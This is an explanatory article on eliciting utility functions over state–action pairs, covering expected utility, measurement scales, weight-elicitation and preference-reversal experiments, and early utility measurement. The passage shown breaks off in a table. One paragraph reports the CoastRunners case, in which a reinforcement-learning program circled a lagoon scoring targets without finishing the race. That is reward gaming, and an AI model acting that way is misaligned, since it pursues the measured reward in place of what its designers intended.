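# Eliciting utility functions from pairwise comparisons

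## What is a utility function over state–action pairs?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible result of a decision, with higher numbers for better results. Decision theory, the study of how choices should follow from what a person believes and wants, uses these numbers to compare options when the results depend on something unknown, such as next year's rain. Hardly anyone can write down their own numbers, but most people can say which of two things they would rather have. Since the 1920s, psychologists, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have developed ways to infer a utility function from such answers.

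### The decision problem

A decision problem consists of actions, states and probabilities. The actions are the decision maker's options. The states are the ways the world may turn out, which she does not control. Exactly one state will occur, and each has a probability. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma sets out such a problem as a matrix with a row for each action and a column for each state. With n actions and m states, the matrix has n × m cells. Each cell holds an outcome, which is what the decision maker gets if she takes that action and that state occurs.

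A utility function over state–action pairs takes one state and one action and returns a single real number. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a method by which a language model advises a person on a decision, writes this function as U(θ, a), where θ is the state and a is the action. The function needs both because the value of an action depends on the state. For example, carrying an umbrella is more useful on a wet day than on a dry one.

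A state–action pair matters to people only because it determines the outcome. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory gave decision problems their standard form, kept outcomes separate from actions and states. Richard Jeffrey, in a rival theory, defined outcomes in enough detail that each one specifies the action and the state. On that definition, as Thoma explains, the pair can stand in for the outcome, so defining utility over pairs loses nothing.

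Deciding how finely to describe a pair is harder. Thoma reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce, under which a description is too coarse if the person would prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Almost every usable decision problem fails this test. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella also cares how far she has to walk and whether she will leave it on the bus. Joyce considers a coarse description good enough when the person has reason to believe that the full description would lead to the same choice.

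Since the decision maker has to act before she learns the state, she compares averages. The expected utility of an action is the utility of taking it in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state and added up over all the states:

EU(a) = Σ π(θ) × U(θ, a), summed over every state θ

Here π(θ) is the probability of the state θ, and the rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The formula uses the same probabilities for every action, which works for weather because the choice of crop or clothing doesn't affect whether it rains. When an action does affect the probabilities, Jeffrey's theory replaces π(θ) with the probability of the state given that action.

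In sequential problems, where one action follows another, "state" also means the situation that the decision maker is in at a given step and can observe before acting, written s. An example is the water level in a farmer's field this morning, which she reads before she opens the sluice. Whether the coming season will be wet is a state in the one-off sense, because she has to plant without knowing it. In sequential problems, the number for a pair (s, a) is usually called the reward.

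### A farmer's choice

A farmer must decide before the rains whether to plant rice or millet. The year will be wet with probability 0.6 and dry with probability 0.4. Rice needs much more water than millet, so she ranks the four pairs from best to worst as follows: rice in a wet year, millet in a wet year, millet in a dry year, rice in a dry year. We give the best pair a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, which Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) describe as customary. The table shows two ways to assign the remaining utilities, which are both for millet.

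| | Millet at 0.6 and 0.5 | Millet at 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, wet year | 1 | 1 |
| Millet, wet year | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Millet, dry year | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Rice, dry year | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of rice | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected utility of millet | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Rice has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 in both columns. If the middle utilities are 0.6 and 0.5, millet's expected utility is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56, so the farmer should plant rice. If they are 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76, so she should plant millet. The better choice changes even though both columns rank the four pairs in the same order.

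The two utility functions differ in how close they put the two millet harvests to the best harvest. Utilities of 0.8 and 0.7 would suit a farmer without savings, for whom any decent crop is nearly as good as the best one and a failed crop is a disaster. Utilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would suit someone who can get through a bad year and minds more about missing the best harvest. Both people would rank the four pairs in the same order, so a ranking alone can't distinguish them.

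The ranking would be enough if one crop were better in both wet and dry years. But rice is better in a wet year and millet in a dry one, so the choice depends on how much better each crop is in the year that suits it. Decisions that people find hard tend to involve this kind of trade-off.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The standard terms for distinguishing a ranking from a measurement come from psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. Stevens's example is the hardness scale for minerals. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too, so the only changes allowed are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to all of them. Centigrade and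 Fahrenheit are interval scales with different zeros and degree sizes, and a formula of the form x′ = ax + b converts between them.

Stevens also worked out which statistics are meaningful on each type of scale. The item at the median stays there under any change that preserves order, but the item at the mean is sure to stay there only if the change has the form ax + b. Expected utility is a mean, so it requires utilities measured on an interval scale.

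Squaring the farmer's utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 gives 1, 0.64, 0.49 and 0, which keeps them in the same order. But millet now has an expected value of 0.58 and rice has 0.60, so the recommendation changes from millet to rice.

Spacing the ranks evenly does not solve the problem. An analyst who turned the farmer's ranking into 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 would get about 0.53 for millet and would recommend rice to everyone with that ranking, including the farmer whose real utilities are 0.8 and 0.7. Stevens mostly tolerated averaging ordinal data because it often leads to fruitful results in practice, but he added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the true intervals are unequal. The intervals for the farmer at 0.8 and 0.7 are very unequal, at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 from top to bottom.

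The changes that an interval scale does allow don't affect the choice. Multiplying all the utilities in the left-hand column by 50 and adding 10 gives 60, 40, 35 and 10. Rice now has an expected utility of 40 and millet 38, so rice is still preferred. Any such change preserves the ranking because the probabilities add up to one, so the expected value of aU + b is a times the old expected value, plus b. Preferences therefore fix a utility function only up to the choice of zero and unit, and Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, notes that an analyst may pick any convenient zero and unit.

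Rescaling preserves the ratios between differences in utility, as Thoma points out. The step from millet in a wet year up to rice in a wet year is four times the step between the two millet harvests, both before rescaling (0.4 against 0.1) and after (20 against 5). The ratios between the utilities themselves can change, so utilities of 1 and 0.5 don't mean that rice in a wet year is "twice as good" as millet in a dry year; on the rescaled numbers the ratio is 60 to 35. Similarly, a utility of 0 means only that a failed rice crop is the worst of the four outcomes, not that it is worth nothing.

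Comparisons between people fail for the same reason. Two farmers may both give their best harvest a 1 and their worst a 0 without caring equally about the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two people who rank the same holiday destinations identically, even with gambles included, though one loves the top choice and the other finds it merely the least bad.

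### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Unlike a ranking of sure outcomes, a ranking of gambles can supply an interval scale. A gamble, or lottery, is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities. For example, planting millet is a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the wet-year harvest and a 0.4 chance of the dry-year one. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a person's preferences between gambles that guarantee an interval-scale utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents these conditions as four axioms.

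1. Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then she finds A at least as good as C.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C, at some probability, is exactly as good to her as B.
4. Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger gamble, with everything else in it unchanged, never makes the gamble worse.

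Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Any two such functions differ only in their zero point and unit of measurement. The theorem covers every gamble over the outcomes, including gambles whose prizes are other gambles. It assumes that she treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to the one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities.

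The farmer's choice illustrates the idea of the proof. By continuity, some gamble between the best and worst harvests seems exactly as good to her as millet in a wet year. The chance of the best harvest in that gamble is the utility of millet in a wet year. Suppose it is 0.6, and the matching chance for millet in a dry year is 0.5. By independence, she can replace each millet harvest with its equivalent gamble without changing how good planting millet seems to her. Planting millet then amounts to a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56 chance of the best harvest, and otherwise the worst. Planting rice is already such a gamble, with a 0.60 chance of the best harvest. The two expected utilities are therefore chances of the same prize, and she chooses rice because its chance is larger.

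If the farmer's preferences satisfy the axioms, she chooses as though she were maximising expected utility, even if she never calculates it. The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Savage later proved a stronger result, which derives both the utilities and the person's own probabilities for the states from preferences between actions.

Whether real preferences fit the axioms, or should, is a separate question. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars, which many people deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of being killed. That seems a fair answer to intuitions about tiny risks, though it does not prove that everyone would accept every such trade.

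In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample to independence that is harder to dismiss. One ticket is drawn from 100, and people choose between two options. The first pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the prize on those 66 tickets is changed to nothing in both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people now take the $2,500. No utility function allows both choices, because the 66 tickets pay the same under either option each time and so cancel out of the comparison. Both times, that leaves 34 chances of $2,400 against 33 chances of $2,500 and one of nothing. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake. Either way, their answers are a problem for anyone trying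 to measure utilities, because no set of numbers fits them.

### Pairwise comparisons and elicitation

In a pairwise comparison, a respondent says which of two options she prefers. The options can be state–action pairs, as when a farmer is asked whether she would rather have planted millet in a wet year or in a dry one. Four pairs allow six such questions, and her ranking of the pairs answers all of them. The options can also be gambles. For example, she might be asked to choose between the wet-year millet harvest for certain and a 70% chance of the best harvest with a 30% chance of the worst. If she takes the certain harvest, and her preferences fit the axioms, its utility is above 0.7 on a scale where the worst harvest is 0 and the best is 1. Her answer gives information about the distances between utilities, which comparing only the four pairs can't provide.

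Eliciting a utility function means working one out by asking a respondent questions. In the process Farquhar describes, the analyst first structures the problem and explains the procedure to the decision maker, then looks for general features of her preferences, such as whether more is always better. Next, the analyst asks her to compare gambles, picks a function that fits her answers, and checks the answers for inconsistencies. The respondent need not be the decision maker. In DeLLMa, for example, the language model ranks the state–action pairs based on the user's stated goal.

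Researchers differ on whether elicitation finds utilities that already exist or constructs them. Boutilier, in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, writes of extracting information from a user, which suggests that the utilities already exist. Liu and colleagues gloss "elicit" as "construct". Thoma describes a related split among philosophers. Realists take utility to be a real psychological quantity, now usually the strength of a desire. Constructivists take it to be only a convenient way to represent preferences, so a person whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function. Suppose the farmer prefers rice to millet, millet to sorghum and sorghum to rice. A realist can treat one of those answers as a mistake and keep trying to measure how strongly she desires each crop. A constructivist would say that the farmer has no utility function until she changes at least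 one of the three preferences.

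## Why not write the utility function down directly?

The most direct way to get a utility function is to have the decision maker assign a number to every state–action pair. The farmer with two crops and two kinds of year would need only four numbers, but most decisions involve far more pairs. Experiments since the 1970s also show that the numbers people give depend heavily on how an analyst asks.

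### The number of outcomes

Outcomes usually differ in several respects, such as price, quality and delay, which decision analysts call attributes. Each extra attribute multiplies the number of possible outcomes, and each extra source of uncertainty multiplies the number of states. Liu and colleagues build their states by having a language model name k factors that could affect the user's goal, with ℓ plausible values for each. A state assigns one value to each factor, so there are ℓ^k states. Five factors with four values each give 1,024 states, so a farmer choosing among seven crops would have 7,168 state–action pairs to score. A sixth such factor would raise the total to 28,672. Liu and colleagues therefore have the model judge only a sample of the pairs.

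An expert can't write one good utility function for everyone to use, because a utility function has to represent a particular person's attitudes. Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012) contrast this with probabilities in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*. The chance of rain should be the same whoever is deciding, so an expert can provide something closer to a single estimate for everyone.

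People's standards can differ widely even for something as ordinary as a car. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, asked 42 graduate students and university staff to name an excellent price and a terrible price for a family sedan. The excellent prices ranged from $10,000 to $22,000 and the terrible ones from $22,000 to $60,000, so $22,000 was excellent to one respondent and terrible to another. These standards also change over time. In 1973, a colleague of Monat's considered 15 cents an excellent price for a gallon of gasoline and 40 cents a terrible one. By 2009, the colleague's figures were $1.25 and $4.00.

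### What an importance weight means

An additive formula cuts the work by scoring each attribute separately and adding up the results. For an option a, the total is:

v(a) = Σ kᵢ × vᵢ(a), summed over every attribute i

Here vᵢ(a) is the option's score on attribute i, and kᵢ is the weight of that attribute. When goals conflict, the weights determine how much of one attribute the person would give up to get more of another. People find these rates of exchange hard to state. They can much more easily say how important each attribute is, and many analysts have used such statements as weights. But an importance weight has no definite meaning until the range of each attribute is known.

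In Monat's example, a buyer choosing among three cars gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The analyst scores the cars on each attribute from 0 (the worst of the three) to 10 (the best).

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance, out of 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style, out of 10 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
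| Total if the price scale runs from $15,900 to $16,100 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.00 |
| Total if the price scale runs from $12,000 to $20,000 | 6.41 | 4.08 | 3.59 |

The Cavalier gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 points for its price and nothing for anything else. The Accord gets nothing for its price and 0.1 × 10 = 1 point for each of the other three attributes, for a total of 3. The formula therefore ranks highest a car that saves $200 but is worst or joint worst on every other attribute.

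Converting points to dollars shows the mistake. On the narrow price scale, $200 is worth 7 points, so 1 point is worth about $29. Moving from the poorest performance to the best is also worth 1 point, so the formula implies that the buyer would refuse to pay $30 for that improvement, which she never said. If the price scale runs from $12,000 to $20,000 instead, 1 point is worth about $1,143 and the Accord wins easily. The last two rows of the table use the same weights and differ only in the price scale.

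The remedy, which decision analysts call the range sensitivity principle, is to shrink an attribute's weight in proportion to its range. Monat calculates that if the scales cover only these three cars, the buyer's weight on price should fall from 0.7 to about 0.18. On those scales, saying that price is seven times as important as style would mean that going from the highest of these prices to the lowest is worth seven times as much as going from the worst of these styles to the best. Few buyers would agree to that when the prices differ by $200.

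### Experiments on range

People rarely make this adjustment in full. In 1978, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants. The students hardly changed their weights when the alternatives changed. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 if a person doesn't change the weights and 1 if she changes them exactly as the theory requires. According to Monat, their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, and Gedenk and Sattler (2005) found the same mean.

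The way the analyst asks makes a considerable difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments:

- For direct importance weights, respondents simply rated how much each attribute mattered.
- For swing weights, they imagined an option with the worst level of every attribute, said which attribute they would most like to raise to its best level, and rated the other improvements against that one.
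- For trade-off weights, they compared two options that differed on two attributes and said how much of one they would give up to improve the other.

In Monat's summary of the results, direct importance weights scored only 0.12 on the index, swing weights scored 0.62, and trade-offs scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Fischer's explanation was that people take ranges into account to the extent that the task makes them compare a gain on one attribute with a gain on another. These results are some of the best evidence for asking people to compare, although even the trade-off weights fell short of what the theory requires.

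An index of 0.62 may still be too low. When Monat recalculated the car example with weights adjusted to that degree, the Cavalier still won, 5.07 to 4.94. Monat built the example to be difficult, with nearly identical prices and a heavy weight on price, and accepts that in many decisions the error would not change the choice.

Respondents may have a sensible reason for holding their weights steady. In experiments by Beattie and Baron in 1991, which Monat also describes, the range had no effect on the weights in five cases out of six. The exception used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that respondents could not connect with anything they knew. People who know a subject seem to bring their own range to it. A buyer who says price matters most is probably thinking of car prices in general, and the analyst misreads her by applying the weight to a gap of $200. However, graduate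 students Goldstein studied in 1990 did change their weights when the range of apartment rents changed, which does not fit this account.

The weights also depend on where the questions start. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from the first value they consider and adjust too little. SMART, a common rating method, starts from the least important attribute, while the swing method starts from the most important. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reviews earlier work reporting that both methods give too much weight to minor attributes and too little to major ones.

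Trade-off questions have no numerical starting point, which removes some of the trouble with scoring, but they introduce a smaller problem because the analyst must choose a reference attribute to compare all the others with. Sun and colleagues had 336 participants weigh up apartments with three attributes, using different reference attributes in turn. The choice of reference significantly affected the weights. Using both the most and the least important attributes as references reduced the bias.

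### Objectives written for machines

Hand-written utilities face a harsher test in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a rule that assigns reward, and the program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. If the rule differs from what the designer wants, the program will learn the behaviour that the rule rewards.

In a well-known early case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average, without finishing the race.

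The error resembles the one in the car example. The points implied an exchange rate between hitting targets and finishing the race, and nobody had checked whether that rate was right. Human players had not exposed the problem, presumably because they already knew they were supposed to finish the race.

### Preference reversals

Asking people to value whole options in money fails in a systematic way, as Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. It fails even though it avoids the trouble with weights and everyone has practice with prices.

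Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. They called the bet with the likely win the P bet, for probability, and the bet with the large win the $ bet.

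In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. According to expected utility theory, that price has the same utility as the bet, so people should put a higher price on the bet they prefer. Yet 127 of the students put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet.

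In the second experiment, participants named the most they would pay for a bet. In the third, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They first received long individual instruction, and they had two chances to reconsider each answer. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic give.

| | Students who chose the P bet: priced the $ bet higher | Students who chose the $ bet: priced the P bet higher |
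|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% of choices | 6% of choices |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

The real-money experiment used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had proposed in 1964 to give sellers a reason to state their true price. After the student named a selling price, a spin of the wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter bought the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise the student played it. The stated price did not affect the offer, so a student who asked too much gained nothing and risked missing a good sale, while one who asked too little risked selling the bet for less than it was worth to her.

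Careless answers can't account for the results. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true preference but sometimes reports it wrongly, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Let p be the probability that the true preference is for the P bet. The observed proportions imply that p(1 − p) was 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. At that maximum, where p is one half, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but one was much more common than the other. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings were as high when they reversed as when they were consistent.

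Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people set prices. The amount to win is already in dollars, so people start from it and reduce it to allow for the odds and the possible loss. They don't reduce it enough, so they price the $ bet too high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. When the $ bet's prize was larger relative to the P bet's, more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the number choosing each bet hardly changed (a correlation of −0.03). Differences in the possible losses affected choices but had no such effect on prices.

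Afterwards the experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Another three changed only when the experimenter described how to exploit them by selling the student the $ bet at her high price, trading it for the P bet she prefers, buying the P bet back at her lower price, and repeating. The remaining two understood the scheme and kept their answers.

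Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, an extended replication in Las Vegas that included bets with negative expected value. Economists were still suspicious. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) ran a series of experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the effect persisted through all their changes to the method (Collins and James, 2015). Cox and Grether (1996) did reduce it by letting a market with several participants set the prices, but that does little to help an analyst who has only one person to question.

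### Found or constructed preferences

The experiments show that people rank gambles differently when they price them than when they choose between them. They don't establish that only the prices are distorted, and Lichtenstein and Slovic warned against inferring utilities from either method. Choices have their own distortions, such as the extra appeal of a guaranteed outcome, which matters for questions about gambles.

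A more radical reading is that there is often no settled preference that either method could find. Riabacke and colleagues report Lichtenstein and Slovic's view that people have definite preferences on some matters and work out others while answering. People are most likely to work out their preferences this way when the options are unfamiliar or their goals conflict, which is also when they would seek help with a decision. The philosophers' dispute between realists and constructivists therefore matters in practice. If a preference forms during the questioning, the method helps to shape it, and asking more questions of the same kind won't uncover an earlier one.

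Farquhar concludes from this research that analysts should use more than one method. In an unfamiliar problem, consistent answers to one method are weak evidence, because the decision maker may be applying a convenient rule of thumb throughout. The preference is probably robust if the results agree, and if they disagree, she at least learns where she has not made up her mind.

### The case for direct scoring

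Despite these problems, direct scoring remains popular, and for good reason. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a rating from 0 to 100 has 101 possible answers and can carry up to 6.7 bits. Rating 100 state–action pairs takes 100 answers. Comparing each of them with every other takes 4,950, and even the most efficient sorting procedure needs at least 525 in the worst case to guarantee the full order. The comparisons would also yield only a ranking, whereas ratings are meant to show how far apart the options are. Riabacke and colleagues note that methods with simple questions are the most common in applied work.

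The reliability of ratings depends on the procedure. Riabacke and colleagues report that people give more stable answers when they rate each attribute from 0 to 100 than when they divide 100 points among the attributes, which forces them to keep track of how many points are left. SMART sets no upper limit on the ratings, so the same person can give quite different numbers on two occasions.

Monat goes further and argues that importance weights are fine but analysts have been pairing them with the wrong scales. If people think of price in terms of every car they know about, the scale should run from the worst price they can imagine to the best. Monat tested this on the 42 respondents with three cars priced within $200 of one another. With these wide scales and plain importance weights, the Saturn scored higher than the Cavalier for every respondent. The Cavalier was $100 cheaper but no better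 in any other way. With swing weights and scales that covered only the three cars, the Cavalier scored higher than the Saturn for 14% of respondents. Two-thirds said they preferred importance weighting. A similar test with televisions also favoured the wide scales, and one with electric guitars found little difference.

These results are encouraging for direct scoring, but Monat picked cases where narrow scales were likely to fail, and judged the answers by which product should win rather than by what the respondents would have bought. Riabacke and colleagues add that people may struggle to name the ends of a wide scale.

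Reversals don't settle the case against ratings either. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the probabilities, while prices depended mainly on the amounts. People pricing bets may have been misled more by having to answer in dollars than by having no second bet to compare. Fischer's results also suggest that comparison is not safer in every respect. His trade-off questions were the most sensitive to range, but they gave the most important attribute more weight than either direct ratings or swing weights did.

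## How was utility first measured from people's choices?

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey outlined a way to measure utility from a person's choices between bets, without asking the person for any numbers. This was difficult because the choice to take a bet depends on both how much someone wants the prize and how likely they think they are to win it. A farmer who turns down a bet on rain may not much want the prize, or she may doubt that it will rain, and her refusal doesn't show which.

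Ramsey got round this by starting with an event that the person considers exactly as likely to happen as not. She must not care about the event for its own sake, as a farmer cares about rain, or her choices would reflect her feelings about it as well as the value of the prizes. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, explain how choices reveal such an event. Suppose one bet pays $10 if the event E happens and $2 if it doesn't, while another pays $2 if E happens and $10 if it doesn't. She would take the first bet if she thought E more likely than not, and the second if she thought it less likely, so if she finds the two bets equally good, she must give E a probability of one half.

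With such an event, the probabilities drop out. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that pays A if E happens and B if it doesn't, and a bet that pays C if E happens and D if it doesn't. Every term in the two expected utilities has the same factor of one half, so U(A) + U(B) = U(C) + U(D), and therefore:

U(A) − U(C) = U(D) − U(B)

A single indifference between bets thus shows that two differences in utility are equal, which is the kind of fact needed to build an interval scale. Once the analyst knows the utilities of enough prizes, they can solve the same equation for the probability that the person assigns to other events. Ramsey did not work out his axioms in detail, and no one based an experiment on them for more than 25 years.

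### Thurstone's hats and shoes

Louis Leon Thurstone, a Chicago psychologist who measured attitudes and mental abilities, ran the first experiment in 1930 at the suggestion of the economist Henry Schultz (Moscati 2004, *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*). The experiment used no bets and was meant to draw one woman's indifference curves. An indifference curve is a line on a graph of two goods that joins all the combinations a person finds equally good. Before Thurstone's experiment, economists had only imagined drawing one.

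Thurstone described a starting bundle to the woman, such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes, and asked her to compare it with more than 200 other bundles of hats and shoes in random order. He marked each bundle on a graph with a plus if she preferred it to the starting bundle and a minus if she didn't, then drew a curve between the pluses and the minuses. Some answers fell on the wrong side, and he disregarded them to keep the curve regular. The best fit had this form:

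k₁ log x₁ + k₂ log x₂ = constant

Here x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods, and k₁ and k₂ are weights. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of the number of hats adds the same satisfaction. If the two weights were equal, 16 hats and 4 pairs of shoes would be exactly as good as 8 of each, because 16 × 4 = 8 × 8.

He then tested the formula by estimating the weights from her choices between hats and shoes and between hats and overcoats, and using them to predict the curves for shoes and overcoats. The predictions agreed well with the curves he drew from her answers. He published the results in 1931.

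Whether Thurstone had measured utility is less clear. Indifference curves show only which bundles are equally good. Multiplying the quantities together, each raised to the power of its weight, gives the same curves as his formula but different differences in utility between them. Thurstone's numbers form an interval scale only if total satisfaction is the sum of the satisfaction from hats and the satisfaction from shoes, which he assumed.

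Most economists ignored the result. Following Vilfredo Pareto, they were learning to use rankings alone to explain what people buy, so they didn't need to measure satisfaction. When Thurstone presented his work to the Econometric Society in 1932, one listener questioned whether utility was measurable, and another pointed out that people's answers can differ from what they do.

In 1942 the statistician W. Allen Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman made the second objection at length. They wrote that a satisfactory experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli", whereas the woman had chosen between imaginary hats. They also doubted that real goods would help. They imagined offering a child combinations of candy and ice cream and requiring the child to eat whatever it chose. The experimenter would have to repeat each offer day after day so that the child could learn what it liked,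 and wait between offers because children enjoy variety. This would yield only one observation, and the child's tastes would change before the experimenter had enough observations for a curve. Wallis and Friedman concluded that a satisfactory experiment was probably impossible.

Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart of Columbia University took up the challenge in a 1951 paper. They thought Thurstone's long list of comparisons "more likely to generate a nervous breakdown than a body of valid evidence". They asked 67 students to rank just three combinations of scrambled eggs and bacon each, rather than questioning one person at length, and the students had to eat everything they chose. Rousseas and Hart then combined the answers into one map, assuming that the students had similar tastes. But some students given the same three combinations ranked them differently, and Moscati doubts that any of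 the students actually ate the food.

The objection to imaginary choices matters for many decisions besides choosing hats, because most people who need help with a decision are comparing outcomes that nobody can give them in advance. For example, an analyst can't create a drought to check whether a farmer meant what she said about her preferences.

### How gambles made measurement respectable

By the 1940s most economists had given up on cardinal utility, meaning utility measured on at least an interval scale. They could have measured it by asking people whether going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from B to C, but that question is about feelings, and purchases don't reveal the answer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book used evidence economists could accept, namely choices between gambles. If a person's choices satisfy the book's axioms, they determine the relative distances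 between her utilities, without anyone asking her how much better one outcome feels than another.

In 1948 Friedman and Savage pointed out that such numbers can also be used to test the theory. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* gives an example in which a person's choices imply utilities of 0 for $500, 0.6 for $600 and 1 for $1,000. Suppose she is also indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of $10,000 and a 0.8 chance of $500. Then 0.2 × u($10,000) = 1, so u($10,000) = 5. She should therefore be indifferent between $600 and a gamble with a 0.12 chance of $10,000 and a 0.88 chance of $500, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. If she prefers one to the other, she is not maximising expected utility.

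Economists argued about the axioms for about ten years. Paul Samuelson, at first a severe critic, accepted them after corresponding with Savage and others. Savage had recast the disputed independence axiom as the sure-thing principle, under which the cases where two options give the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Allais continued to reject it and led the opposition at a conference in Paris in 1952.

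According to Lenfant's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, the supporters also stopped treating utilities as amounts of satisfaction and began presenting them as a device for predicting choices. Robert Strotz wrote in 1953 that measurement "is always invented and never discovered". On that view, an economist could use an interval scale for gambles and rankings for everything else without contradiction.

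### Mosteller and Nogee's poker dice

Frederick Mosteller, a Harvard statistician who had taken up experimental psychology, wanted to try measuring utility in real people. He planned the experiment in letters to Friedman and Savage, with some advice from Wallis, and ran it between February and May 1949 with Philip Nogee, a PhD student in psychology. He and Nogee published the results in 1951.

The respondents were ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Each received $1 at the start of a session to gamble with. The experimenters showed them a card with a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, and an amount of money. A respondent could refuse the bet or accept it and roll five dice. He won the stated amount if his roll beat the hand on the card and lost 5 cents otherwise. The experimenters told everyone the true odds.

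People don't always give the same answer to the same offer, as Thurstone had argued in 1927, and nobody can observe indifference directly. Mosteller and Nogee solved both problems by repeating their offers over several weeks. They counted a respondent as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time. To find such a bet, they kept the odds fixed and varied the prize, because they thought most people understand money better than probabilities.

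Refusing the bet leaves a person with nothing gained or lost, so they set u(0) = 0 and u(−5¢) = −1. At the point of indifference, a bet with winning probability p has the same expected utility as refusing it:

p × u(gain) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 0, so u(gain) = (1 − p)/p

Suppose a player has a one in six chance of beating a hand. The prize that makes him indifferent to betting then has a utility of (5/6)/(1/6) = 5. If a student usually refuses this bet when the prize is 20 cents, accepts it half the time at 30 cents and nearly always accepts it at 40 cents, then 30 cents has a utility of 5 for him. Someone who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent at 25 cents, so this student wants another 5 cents for taking the risk.

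Seven hands with different odds gave seven points on each respondent's curve. The last column of the table shows the prize that would make each bet fair, calculated from the odds.

| Chance of winning | Utility of the prize at indifference | Prize that makes the bet fair |
|---|---|---|
| 66.67% | 0.5 | 2.5¢ |
| 49.75% | 1 | 5¢ |
| 33.22% | 2 | 10¢ |
| 16.67% | 5 | 25¢ |
| 8.95% | 10 | 51¢ |
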